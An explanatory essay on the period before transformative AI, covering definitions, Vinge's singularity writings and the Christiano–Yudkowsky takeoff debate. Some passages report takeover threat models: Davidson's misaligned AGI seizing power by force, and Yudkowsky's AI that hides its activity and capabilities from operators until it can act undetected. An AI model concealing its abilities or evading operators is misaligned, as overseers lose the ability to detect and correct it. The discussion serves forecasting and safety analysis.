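# The period of social change before transformative AI: arguments, forecasts and fiction

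## What the period before transformative AI is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about whether the economy, governments and the ways people find out what is true will still resemble today's when it arrives. If they do, people in government offices might still write the memos, most tax might still come from wages, and a photograph might still count as evidence. Otherwise, those offices might be nearly empty, in a country that has spent ten years rewriting its tax code and rules of evidence because of weaker AI.

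The length of the period before transformative AI matters to anyone making plans. Tom Davidson, who modelled the transition in his *Takeoff speeds report*, points out that a longer period gives weaker systems more time to change world politics and the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Detailed plans made now may not fit such a world, and he suggests that people worried about the long-term future might then do better to build general influence. A longer period also leaves more time for clear evidence of danger to appear while people can still act on it.

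### How large a change counts

The usual definition of transformative AI goes back to a grant-maker choosing its priorities. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

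- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself drive the transition, for instance as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

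Neither version strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

Transformative AI need not be artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. Davidson's requires AI to do virtually every cognitive task, including the cognitive parts of manual jobs, such as the looking, listening and planning in a plumber's work. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than any of these. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to qualify while remaining poor at much else. Transformative AI could therefore come before AGI, and well before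 superintelligence.

Readers tended to underestimate the size of the change Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he wrote for, later published a clarifying note, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. In these charts, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than any change shown for the Black Death, the two world wars or the later industrial revolutions.

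If AI must match the agricultural or industrial revolution to count as transformative, AI that changes daily life only as much as electricity did falls short. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) instead divides the term into three levels. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI causes such change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a key sign of it is a widespread rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI causes change extreme enough to alter long-run trends in measures of human progress, and it is the only level that includes changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial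 revolutions.

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", and what they call simply "transformative AI" would not meet his definition. A society could therefore go through an upheaval as large as electrification and still be in the period before transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

It need not happen in that order, though. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that nuclear weapons permanently changed war without leading, at least directly, to any broader transformation. They also allow that a sudden technical breakthrough could bring radical change with no smaller change beforehand as a warning.

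### Intelligence explosion, singularity and takeoff

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very quickly. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could build one better than itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that in an explosion driven by software, the loop must sustain itself, so that progress accelerates even with no growth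 in computing power or in the number of human researchers. AI that only helps engineers work somewhat faster does not meet this condition.

The singularity is a break in human history, which makes it a broader idea than an intelligence explosion, a process within AI development. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older models of human affairs stop applying. He allowed for routes to it that involve no AI, such as biological improvement of the human mind.

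Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI with overwhelming influence. According to the research project AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed calling a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defined "slow" by the growth of world output, the value of all goods and services produced in a year. By his definition, a takeoff of a few years can count as slow, though it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

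A more serious ambiguity is whether "takeoff" refers to AI's capabilities or its impact. Davidson separates the two. Capability takeoff is about how quickly AI's abilities improve as systems approach and then surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is about how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one.

Suppose a company finishes an AGI this winter, and the law or the company's own safety concerns keep anyone from using it. Capability has taken off, but hospitals and building sites look just as they did last year. If the restrictions then loosen gradually over several decades, a fast capability takeoff will have led to a slow impact takeoff.

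The effects of AI can also arrive over a shorter span than the abilities did, if organisations adopt better systems with less delay. In Davidson's extreme version, regulation holds back nearly all economic effect until an AGI whose aims conflict with human ones suddenly takes power by force. He considers impact takeoff probably more important than capability takeoff and harder to forecast, since more factors affect it. Benchmark scores are evidence about capability, whereas the state of the civil servant's office is a matter of impact.

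### Where the period begins and ends

The intermediate period is the time between AI's first large effects on society and the arrival of transformative AI or a singularity, though both endpoints are disputed.

When the period begins depends on what counts as a "large" effect. Davidson suggests calling AI's economic effect significant once it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output. For a measure based on growth, his starting point is when the world economy grows by 5% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%. He calls such starting points "pretty arbitrary", and they would differ for unemployment, military power or technological progress, since AI might change an army years before it changes employment.

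Others define the period so loosely that it began long ago. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected statements from 2018 in which the consultancy Deloitte, the Brookings Institution and the White House each described AI as already transforming finance, the world or American life. Heavy spending on AI does not settle whether the period has begun. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats AI investment, firms' use of AI and the electricity demand of data centres as preconditions for a deeper reorganisation of the economy, not as proof of growth. That seems right, because a firm can pay for AI for years before changing how it works.

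Writers disagree about what AI must be able to do for the period to end. The economics paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term "transformative AI" for AI that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans and thereby, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. That is much stricter than Karnofsky's threshold of half of world wages, and it would put the end of the period later. But the phrase "if implemented" would move the end earlier, since AI could meet the definition before anyone has lost a job to it.

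The end of the period also depends on when a transformation counts as having happened. Open Philanthropy distinguishes between an effect that developments have more or less "locked in" and one that people have already felt. It says the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it still lay ahead. In the growth figures that Davidson reproduces, the doubling time of world output was 223 years in 1820, 83 years in 1870 and 33 years in 1913. The choice between "locked in" and "felt" can therefore move the end date by most of a century, and someone living in 1810 would have seen little sign of the transformation in the output figures.

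The period might also have no length, if AI has no large effect until the breakthrough that makes it transformative.

### Three cases

The internet changed work, politics and the way people look things up. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a historical scheme in which the merging of computers and telecommunications is the fifth great technological transformation since 1770. The internet's spread does not belong to the intermediate period, however, because AI did not cause it. World economic growth did not speed up either. Davidson's figures give a doubling time for world output of 15 years in 1977, 23 in 2000 and 19 in 2019. Daily life can become unrecognisable to an earlier generation without a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so a sense that everything has changed is a poor test for the start of the period. Vinge would have drawn the line elsewhere, because he listed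 the internet among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence and thought it might produce it before any other route did. If the period is dated by the approach of a singularity, whatever the cause, the 1990s could belong to it.

It is harder to classify 2026. Inside the companies that build AI, the change is already large. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. These figures are self-reported, but they describe a way of working that differs from that of two years ago. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that some version of the self-improvement loop is also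 running. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, describes AI's economic effects as disappointing so far beyond narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. The intermediate period has begun if a deep change in one industry, software, is enough, but there is not yet evidence of a broad rise in productivity like the one electricity eventually brought. Transformative AI, which would end the period, has not arrived by Karnofsky's definition, since current systems still need people to step in on some tasks and have not led to change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

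Vinge imagined a world in which AI stalls permanently below human level. Engineers fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing better hardware, performance curves flatten, and people are left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered it plausible that, even without further technical advances, wider use of existing AI in surveillance or autonomous weapons could irreversibly change policing or war.

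A world where AI stalls in this way may enter the intermediate period and never leave it. Historians would presumably call those years something else, since nothing larger followed, but the people living through them could not know that. Calling any current year part of the intermediate period is therefore partly a prediction. Transformative AI could also still arrive after a halt short of AGI, because AI that remains worse than people at most things might meet Karnofsky's threshold by speeding up a few important sciences.

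### Two expectations

People who expect transformative AI disagree about how much the world will change before it arrives. Some expect large changes first. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this path as a "turbocharged economy", in which systems capable of increasingly ambitious tasks drive growth across many sectors. According to Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), "things might already be very different" by the time the biggest challenges arrive. By the time governments had to deal with superintelligence, years of weaker AI would have changed their budgets, their rivals and perhaps their ideas about whom to believe.

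Others expect the world before transformative AI to be much like the present one. Forethought calls this path a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off the explosion and the world suddenly faces extremely advanced and possibly rogue systems. Governments would have to respond with the laws, staff and habits they already had.

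## Vinge on the approach to the singularity

Vinge expected years of visible social change before the singularity, but he also thought it might arrive with almost no warning. He developed both ideas in essays and talks between 1993 and 2010. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2010 he still held to those dates.

At a conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) advised against trusting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection, including his own. He preferred to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. A symptom would be a reason to take a scenario more seriously, but not proof that it would happen. One of his four scenarios, ubiquitous law enforcement, needed only a few more years of better hardware and some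 spectacular, malignant software. It involved no superhuman minds, so a country could change a great deal without being near a singularity.

### Symptoms of the approach

The symptom closest to ordinary life is the automation of increasingly high-level jobs. When Vinge wrote his 1993 essay, symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design already spared engineers much of their drudgery. He expected machines to take over more advanced work, leaving truly productive work to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He thought the old predictions of technological unemployment, in which machines eliminate work faster than people can find more, would finally come true.

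The elite need not shrink at the same time as unemployment rises. A few people might do nearly all the productive work while everyone else still had a job of some kind, so low unemployment would not show that the elite had stopped shrinking. Vinge also seems to have been unsure whether technological unemployment had already begun. In the text he gave to a NASA symposium in March 1993, he wrote that people were seeing it arrive. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the same essay, Vinge (1993) put it in the future.

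Vinge expected another symptom of the approaching singularity to be that ideas would spread ever faster, and even the most radical would soon be commonplace. When he began writing fiction, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age, though he saw the same thing happening to others. This evidence is thin because it rests on the impressions of one writer and the people he knew.

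Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully ran into an "opaque wall" only a few decades ahead, and Vinge expected people in other creative fields to meet it too. Comic-book writers had told him they worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He expected the public to remain unconvinced at first and critics of machine intelligence to keep getting good press for a while, because it was reasonable to doubt that hardware weaker than a brain could match the human mind.

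Fifteen years later the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), which closed with Vinge's essay *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008). Vinge borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared the boundary between human and machine work to a shoreline. There was once a whole continent of tasks that only people could do. By the end of the 1900s the water had risen so far that only an archipelago remained, and Vinge suggested asking whether any of its islands was safe. This restates the 1993 symptom in a form that is easier to check, because someone can list the tasks that still need a person and see which ones machines take over.

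He also pointed to demand for better computer hardware. Manufacturers improve chips because customers pay for better ones, and customers pay as long as programmers find good uses for them. If demand held up, hardware could keep improving exponentially for some time.

### If superhuman minds never come

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Vinge himself saw the superhuman mind as the essential part of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

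Vinge did not spell out his reasoning, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct. With better tools, human inventors can produce devices, drugs and data faster than other people can learn to use them. Somebody still has to understand each invention and reorganise a workplace around it, and that person thinks no faster than before. A hospital might buy a new diagnostic system every year and never finish training its staff on the last one. Superhuman minds could both create inventions and learn to use them.

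A glut of this kind would be hard to distinguish from the years before a singularity. *The Singularity* (Long Now Foundation, 2004) summarises a talk in which Bruce Sterling, another science-fiction writer, called Vinge's phrase a great description of the present. If Sterling was right, people can live with unabsorbed riches for decades, and the riches alone are not enough to tell whether a larger change is coming.

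Vinge therefore looked for separate symptoms of a singularity that was not going to happen. His 1993 essay had imagined hardware performance levelling off. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints that essay with notes he wrote in 2003, in which he says it missed the strongest argument against a singularity. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman, because the software would be too complex for them to manage. He offered a half-joking law for this world, in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

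E = k log H

Under this law, every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can achieve. If hardware power rises a thousandfold, from a thousand units to a million, the software becomes only twice as effective. Exponential progress in chips would then give users slow, steady improvement rather than runaway growth.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how such a failure might unfold, in a period he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Software projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until money can no longer hide the failures and the owners abandon the projects. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same moment. Customers then lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow their schedules,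 and Moore's Law (the regular doubling of chip density) fails with no physical barrier in sight. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it depended on new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest, so people end up with superb entertainment and huge databases that they cannot exploit.

Hardware improves at first in both futures, so raw computing power is a poor guide to which one is coming. In the 2003 notes, Vinge names two better trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel and networked systems. The second kind of progress has happened. Companies now build their leading AI systems by training neural networks, a method loosely modelled on the brain, on large parallel machines. That removes one reason to expect the Age of Failed Dreams, though it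 does not show that such systems will become superhuman in everything.

### Soft and hard takeoff

Vinge distinguished between a soft takeoff, in which the passage through the singularity is gradual, and a hard takeoff, in which it is very short, but his figures for each varied. In the 2003 notes, a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one lasts decades or perhaps more than a century. In the USENIX talk of April 2005, a hard takeoff takes days or hours and a soft one takes years. At the Accelerating Change conference that September, Vinge (2005) said that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". A soft one would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A five-year transition is therefore soft by his 2005 definitions but neither soft nor hard by those of 2003.

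Vinge's 2008 essay describes how a hard takeoff might start. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, a research group is trying variations on its general theory when one experiment finally succeeds, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". Vinge thought this possible for two reasons. Malicious software such as the Slammer worm had already shown how quickly code can spread. Early humans had also changed their surroundings orders of magnitude faster than other animals could, so a similar advance beyond humans might bring similar runaway change.

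The worm shows that code can be copied quickly once it exists. But to transform the physical world, a superhuman program that reached every computer in an afternoon would still have to wait for factories and laboratories, unless it could achieve its goals through the networks alone. The rise of humans was fast compared with evolution, but it took far longer than a hundred hours. Vinge's reasons make a sudden spread of capability plausible, but give less support to a sudden change in the physical world.

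Vinge found hope only in a soft takeoff, which would leave people time to act. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to a natural disaster and thought it quite possibly "beyond any rational planning". It might be the side effect of an innocent experiment, an accidental success in marketing, or the climax of an arms race, which he feared most. In his 2003 notes, two states race to build superhuman power, the equivalent of decades of espionage takes place in the final hours, and people surrender all control to some very destructive goal. A soft takeoff would allow planning and careful experiment, and in the USENIX talk he added that there might be time "to create good feeling with the new entities".

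A soft takeoff would give people more time, but they might not use it well. Vinge argued in the 1993 essay that even governments in deadly fear of superhuman machines would keep building them, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage that a rival would otherwise take. That pressure would continue throughout a soft takeoff. His case for hope is better read as a claim that a slow transition can go well, whereas the outcome of a very fast one would depend mostly on luck.

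Vinge thought bans on research were futile, so he looked to intelligence amplification, which means using computers to extend what human minds can do. Researchers who had grown cleverer along with their machines might keep up with events as the singularity approached. This might not slow the transition, but it would give people some thoughtful control over it. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive than people with godlike powers. Vinge accepted most of the objection, but answered that the research should be public and benefit as many people as possible.

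### Signs of the approach and warning of the moment

Vinge may seem to have contradicted himself. If automation replaces workers in one profession after another before the singularity, a hard takeoff has obvious precursors.

Vinge's own comparison with avalanches mostly reconciles the symptoms he described in 1993 with his phrase "without obvious precursors". A ski patroller can see that heavy snow has fallen on a steep slope and close the area without knowing which minute the slope will give way or which skier will set it off. Like the snow, the symptoms are signs of growing risk. They build up over years as the world nears a state in which a singularity could happen. "Without obvious precursors" makes most sense if it means that nothing would warn people that the event will start this week. Unemployment figures could not provide that warning anyway, since they are published monthly and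 the whole transition might take four days.

The 1993 essay also suggests how the same process could produce slow symptoms and a sudden onset. Vinge expected software to be a harder problem than hardware, with many false starts, so machines would probably not become self-aware until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. Meanwhile, lesser programs running on that hardware would take over more and more work. When somebody found the missing idea, the machines to run it would already exist. Researchers might be as surprised as anyone, and he imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

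The two claims agree only partly, though. Vinge expected automation to rise before either a hard or a soft takeoff, so symptoms cannot show which is coming. A hard takeoff could also arrive without symptoms, if researchers found the missing idea before lesser programs had spread through the economy. In a soft takeoff, people cannot agree on when the transition began, so they cannot separate the events that came before it from the transition itself.

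In his talk *Species of Mind*, Vinge (2010) asked what people had learned since 1993. He thought they had learned nothing about the world after the singularity, because its leading actors would be more intelligent than anyone trying to describe them. He said that whether they had learned anything about the run-up "should be a more tractable question", and answered "maybe 'yes'". During the run-up, the leading actors are still human and researchers can observe the technologies involved. He named self-driving cars and machine translation as fields to follow over the next few years, and said it would be a revelation in itself if some problems resisted all efforts.

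In the same talk, Vinge said that watching these developments from year to year felt like watching an avalanche rather than a trend. He had used the same image in 2005 for the event still to come, but now he applied it to the approach. He also cited a new precedent, the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years, and thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades. That comparison fits a long transition with many developments better than one lasting a hundred hours.

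### The 1998 discussion and social shear

Hanson had pressed Vinge in 1998 on how fast progress would be, in a debate on the Extropians mailing list, which was for people interested in radical technological change. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) disagreed about whether faster computers would bring faster progress. Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, while computers had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. He reckoned that even if total computing power came to drive the economy, output might double every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year, so the world economy could grow far faster than it ever has and still fall short of Vinge's scenario.

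The programmer Hal Finney replied that there might not yet be enough computing power to matter, and that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Existing equipment and ordinary human caution slow the adoption of new things, so laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society as a whole could take them in. He suggested that the result could be "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back, and others trying to hold society together. In engineering, shear is the strain in a material when its layers slide past one another. Unlike Vinge's glut, in which society as a whole fails to absorb its riches, Finney's version has some groups absorbing them and leaving the rest behind.

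In his own contribution, Vinge divided the possibilities into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He said that betting would be "really foolish", but ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from networks of small processors in everyday objects, as the most likely. He ranked no singularity second, a scenario in which nobody learns to manage the complexity of software. He did not defend the ranking. Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow once there were superhumans. The complaint is fair about speed, since Vinge offered analogies for a hard takeoff but never a model of one. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that the singularity had in a sense already happened, because companies and markets can make things that no single mind understands.

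Hanson did not think social shear was new either. He answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited growth. That is a good reason not to treat every gap between early and late adopters as a sign of the singularity, but it does not refute Finney's suggestion, which was about how large the gap becomes. If laboratories speed up while cautious people adopt new things no faster than before, the gap between them grows every year. An office five years behind its competitors can copy them, but it may struggle to do so if five years bring as much change as fifty used to.

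## The argument that weaker AI changes the world first

Robin Hanson, who had pressed Vinge on the speed of progress in 1998, debated the question publicly with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ten years later. Hanson expected AI to change the economy gradually, as the steam engine and the railway had. Yudkowsky expected the step from human-like AI to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, recounts this history and presents Paul Christiano as the later champion of the gradual view.

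Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that weaker AI would radically change the world before anyone built superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then debated in an online chat. Christiano thought the two sides differed mainly over whether weaker AI would change the world first.

Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff means AI has larger effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from today. Christiano meant sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and people disagree about when that will be.

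### Christiano's argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, someone will build AI that is slightly weaker, since a worse version of something is easier to make.
2. The slightly weaker AI will be nearly as useful. It could make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owners almost as large a military advantage.
3. People will put the weaker AI to use.
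4. Extremely powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world where, in Christiano's words, "crazy stuff is already happening".

Christiano thought history supported his view, because most major inventions had cruder predecessors that were already useful. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

He supported the premise about use with an argument about investors. If a group can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half that sum to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. He also expected deployment delays to shrink gradually. Organisations are slow to adopt current AI and would adopt very powerful AI quickly, so the time they take to adopt AI of intermediate power should fall somewhere in between.

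These premises don't establish how long the weaker AI has to act before the powerful one arrives. If it has only a week, all three could be true without the world changing first. Christiano judged that years would probably pass between AI that pushes economic growth to about 50% a year and AI that pushes it to 100%. Many of Yudkowsky's objections are reasons to think the gap could be much shorter.

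The length of the gap affects who can influence the outcome, as well as how much time people have to prepare. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that the result depends on ordinary political and economic competition if change is gradual, but that whoever owns the first transformative AI controls what follows if change is sudden.

### A test based on world output

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He defined this as slow takeoff and any other outcome as fast takeoff. He also expected an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

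If output doubles in T years, its average annual growth rate is 2^(1/T) − 1:

| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

These are averages, so a four-year doubling can begin with a year of ordinary growth and end with a year of very fast growth. Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones. Other writers dispute that, but the test makes the disagreement more precise.

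Yudkowsky could state his own expectation in the same terms. He thought world output would grow at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, and that the AI would then consume the solar system within days. If what the AI produces for itself counts as output, that expansion would be the first one-year doubling, with no four-year doubling before it.

### Precursors that come too late

Yudkowsky agreed that something slightly weaker nearly always comes first, but thought it might come too late to matter. For example, an hour before physicists at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, the same pile of material was a reactor that almost worked.

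A nuclear reaction sustains itself when each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. If the average is 0.999, the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows, and a single split atom leads to about 22,000 splits in the 10,000th round. The two reactors are nearly identical, but only the second is a source of power. Yudkowsky similarly argued that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

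Christiano replied that such jumps are rare where many well-funded groups are working on the same problem. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional players of the board game Go. Christiano thought AlphaGo had advanced so far because individual programmers had written the best earlier Go programs, while a large laboratory built AlphaGo. Even so, he estimated that the jump was equal to a few years of progress. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time anyone could build extremely powerful AI, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer.

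The next day Yudkowsky answered that the industry might spend its trillions on the wrong thing. The Wright brothers succeeded in a world that already spent heavily on other ways to travel. Similarly, someone might put $1 billion into the approach that leads to powerful AI before anyone else had put $100 million into it. He allowed that powerful AI might instead come from the part of the field that everyone was funding, but thought this less typical of the history of technology. Christiano conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total AI research spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

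The premise about precursors therefore depends partly on where transformative AI comes from. If it is a larger or better-trained version of products that companies already sell, its weaker predecessors will have been on the market for years. If it needs an idea that hardly anyone is funding, its predecessors may never have been used outside a laboratory.

### Small improvements with large effects

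Even if the weaker AI comes years earlier, it might be of little use. Yudkowsky's main example was the chimpanzee, which he estimated has at least 95% of the technology in the human brain but has had less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. He found the same pattern in business, where nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

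Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example in his essay and thought it the best argument against his view. He replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so a few small changes could greatly improve those skills. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on making their systems useful, and will make any small change that brings a large gain as soon as they find it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap overnight when it finally sets one up, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

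Yudkowsky was not persuaded, arguing that whatever evolution was selecting for, it turned a chimp-like animal into a human by adding relatively few genes, and humans could learn nuclear physics as well as make flint tools. So at least one small change to a mind can bring very broad new abilities, and AI researchers might find another. This shows that a jump is possible, but not that AI will develop the same way. Nor does Christiano's answer show that AI's usefulness must rise smoothly, since it only explains why AI might differ from evolution.

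AI ability can also rise steadily while its effects arrive all at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, changes society completely.

Yudkowsky's example of such a threshold was concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would still expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious, but one that could hide everything might act at once. The operators would see no bad behavior before then. If AIs also hid how capable they were, the economy would gain less from them than it could, and economic output would give people even less warning.

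In the chat, Christiano asked for a precedent, arguing that if an AI could go from useless to world-changing in one step, some AI products should go from earning nothing to earning $100 billion a year in one step. He expected poor coding assistants to improve gradually and speed up programmers a great deal long before AI became powerful enough to threaten the world. Yudkowsky did not expect such sudden profits either, because he thought regulators would prevent them.

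### Regulation and deployment

Yudkowsky argued that the modern economy blocks most improvements, however clever. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and getting permission to sell it took nearly all the remaining time, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would save almost no time. AI could help to build houses, but local rules often forbid new houses. A company close to building world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a fully self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

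On this view, people could build one useful system after another while output continued as before. Only AI powerful enough to bypass governments would avoid the delay, and Yudkowsky expected such AI to be lethal.

Christiano replied that regulators have less control over factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky answered that governments everywhere often make the same mistake. For example, every developed country restricts immigration, though he believed open borders would greatly increase world output.

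Each reply covers only part of the economy. Christiano's list is strongest for businesses that sell to other businesses, and weak for housing and medicine, where households spend much of their money. But world output could double in four years even if those two sectors didn't grow. If they made up a third of output, the rest of the economy would have to grow two and a half times, or about 26% a year instead of the 19% needed if every sector grew at the same rate. This calculation holds prices fixed. As people grew richer, they might spend more of their income on scarce housing and medical care, which would slow measured growth further.

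Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day changed their minds. His argument therefore depends on people adopting weaker AI fairly steadily. Near the end of the chat, he said his main update was that Yudkowsky did not expect a hugely profitable AI to come from nowhere, even if a world-ending one could.

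### Self-improvement

Christiano applied the premise about precursors to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano needed "before" to mean several years rather than several days. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being able to build AI. That is an instant by the standards of evolution, and Yudkowsky thought the equivalent for AI might be a month or an hour.

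Christiano replied that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He expected that at some point AI would double the speed of AI research as a whole, even with the remaining bottlenecks. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, the next doubling three months, and so on. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another should have been able to do so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that one.

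A simple equation shows what he meant. Let Q be the quality of AI. People improve it at a constant rate c, and AI adds improvements in proportion to its own quality, at a rate r:

dQ/dt = c + rQ

Q rises in nearly a straight line while it is small, and growth becomes exponential once rQ is larger than c. When rQ equals c, AI contributes as much as people do, so progress is only twice as fast as with people alone. One reader of the published exchange suggested a model of this kind, and Christiano agreed that it was the right sort to discuss.

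Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to identify such a crossover. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been "exactly as fast" as evolution. Christiano suggested tracking how the computing power needed for a given task changes from year to year, or how quickly Go programs gain rating points. Yudkowsky agreed that the computing power could be measured but was not sure it was relevant to what mattered.

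Even Christiano's version of this loop would end within 24 months if the first doubling took twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. That is much longer than Yudkowsky's hour or month, but too short to contain a four-year doubling of world output. Christiano's test can therefore be met only if weaker AI has large effects on the rest of the economy before the loop begins.

### A toy model of the test

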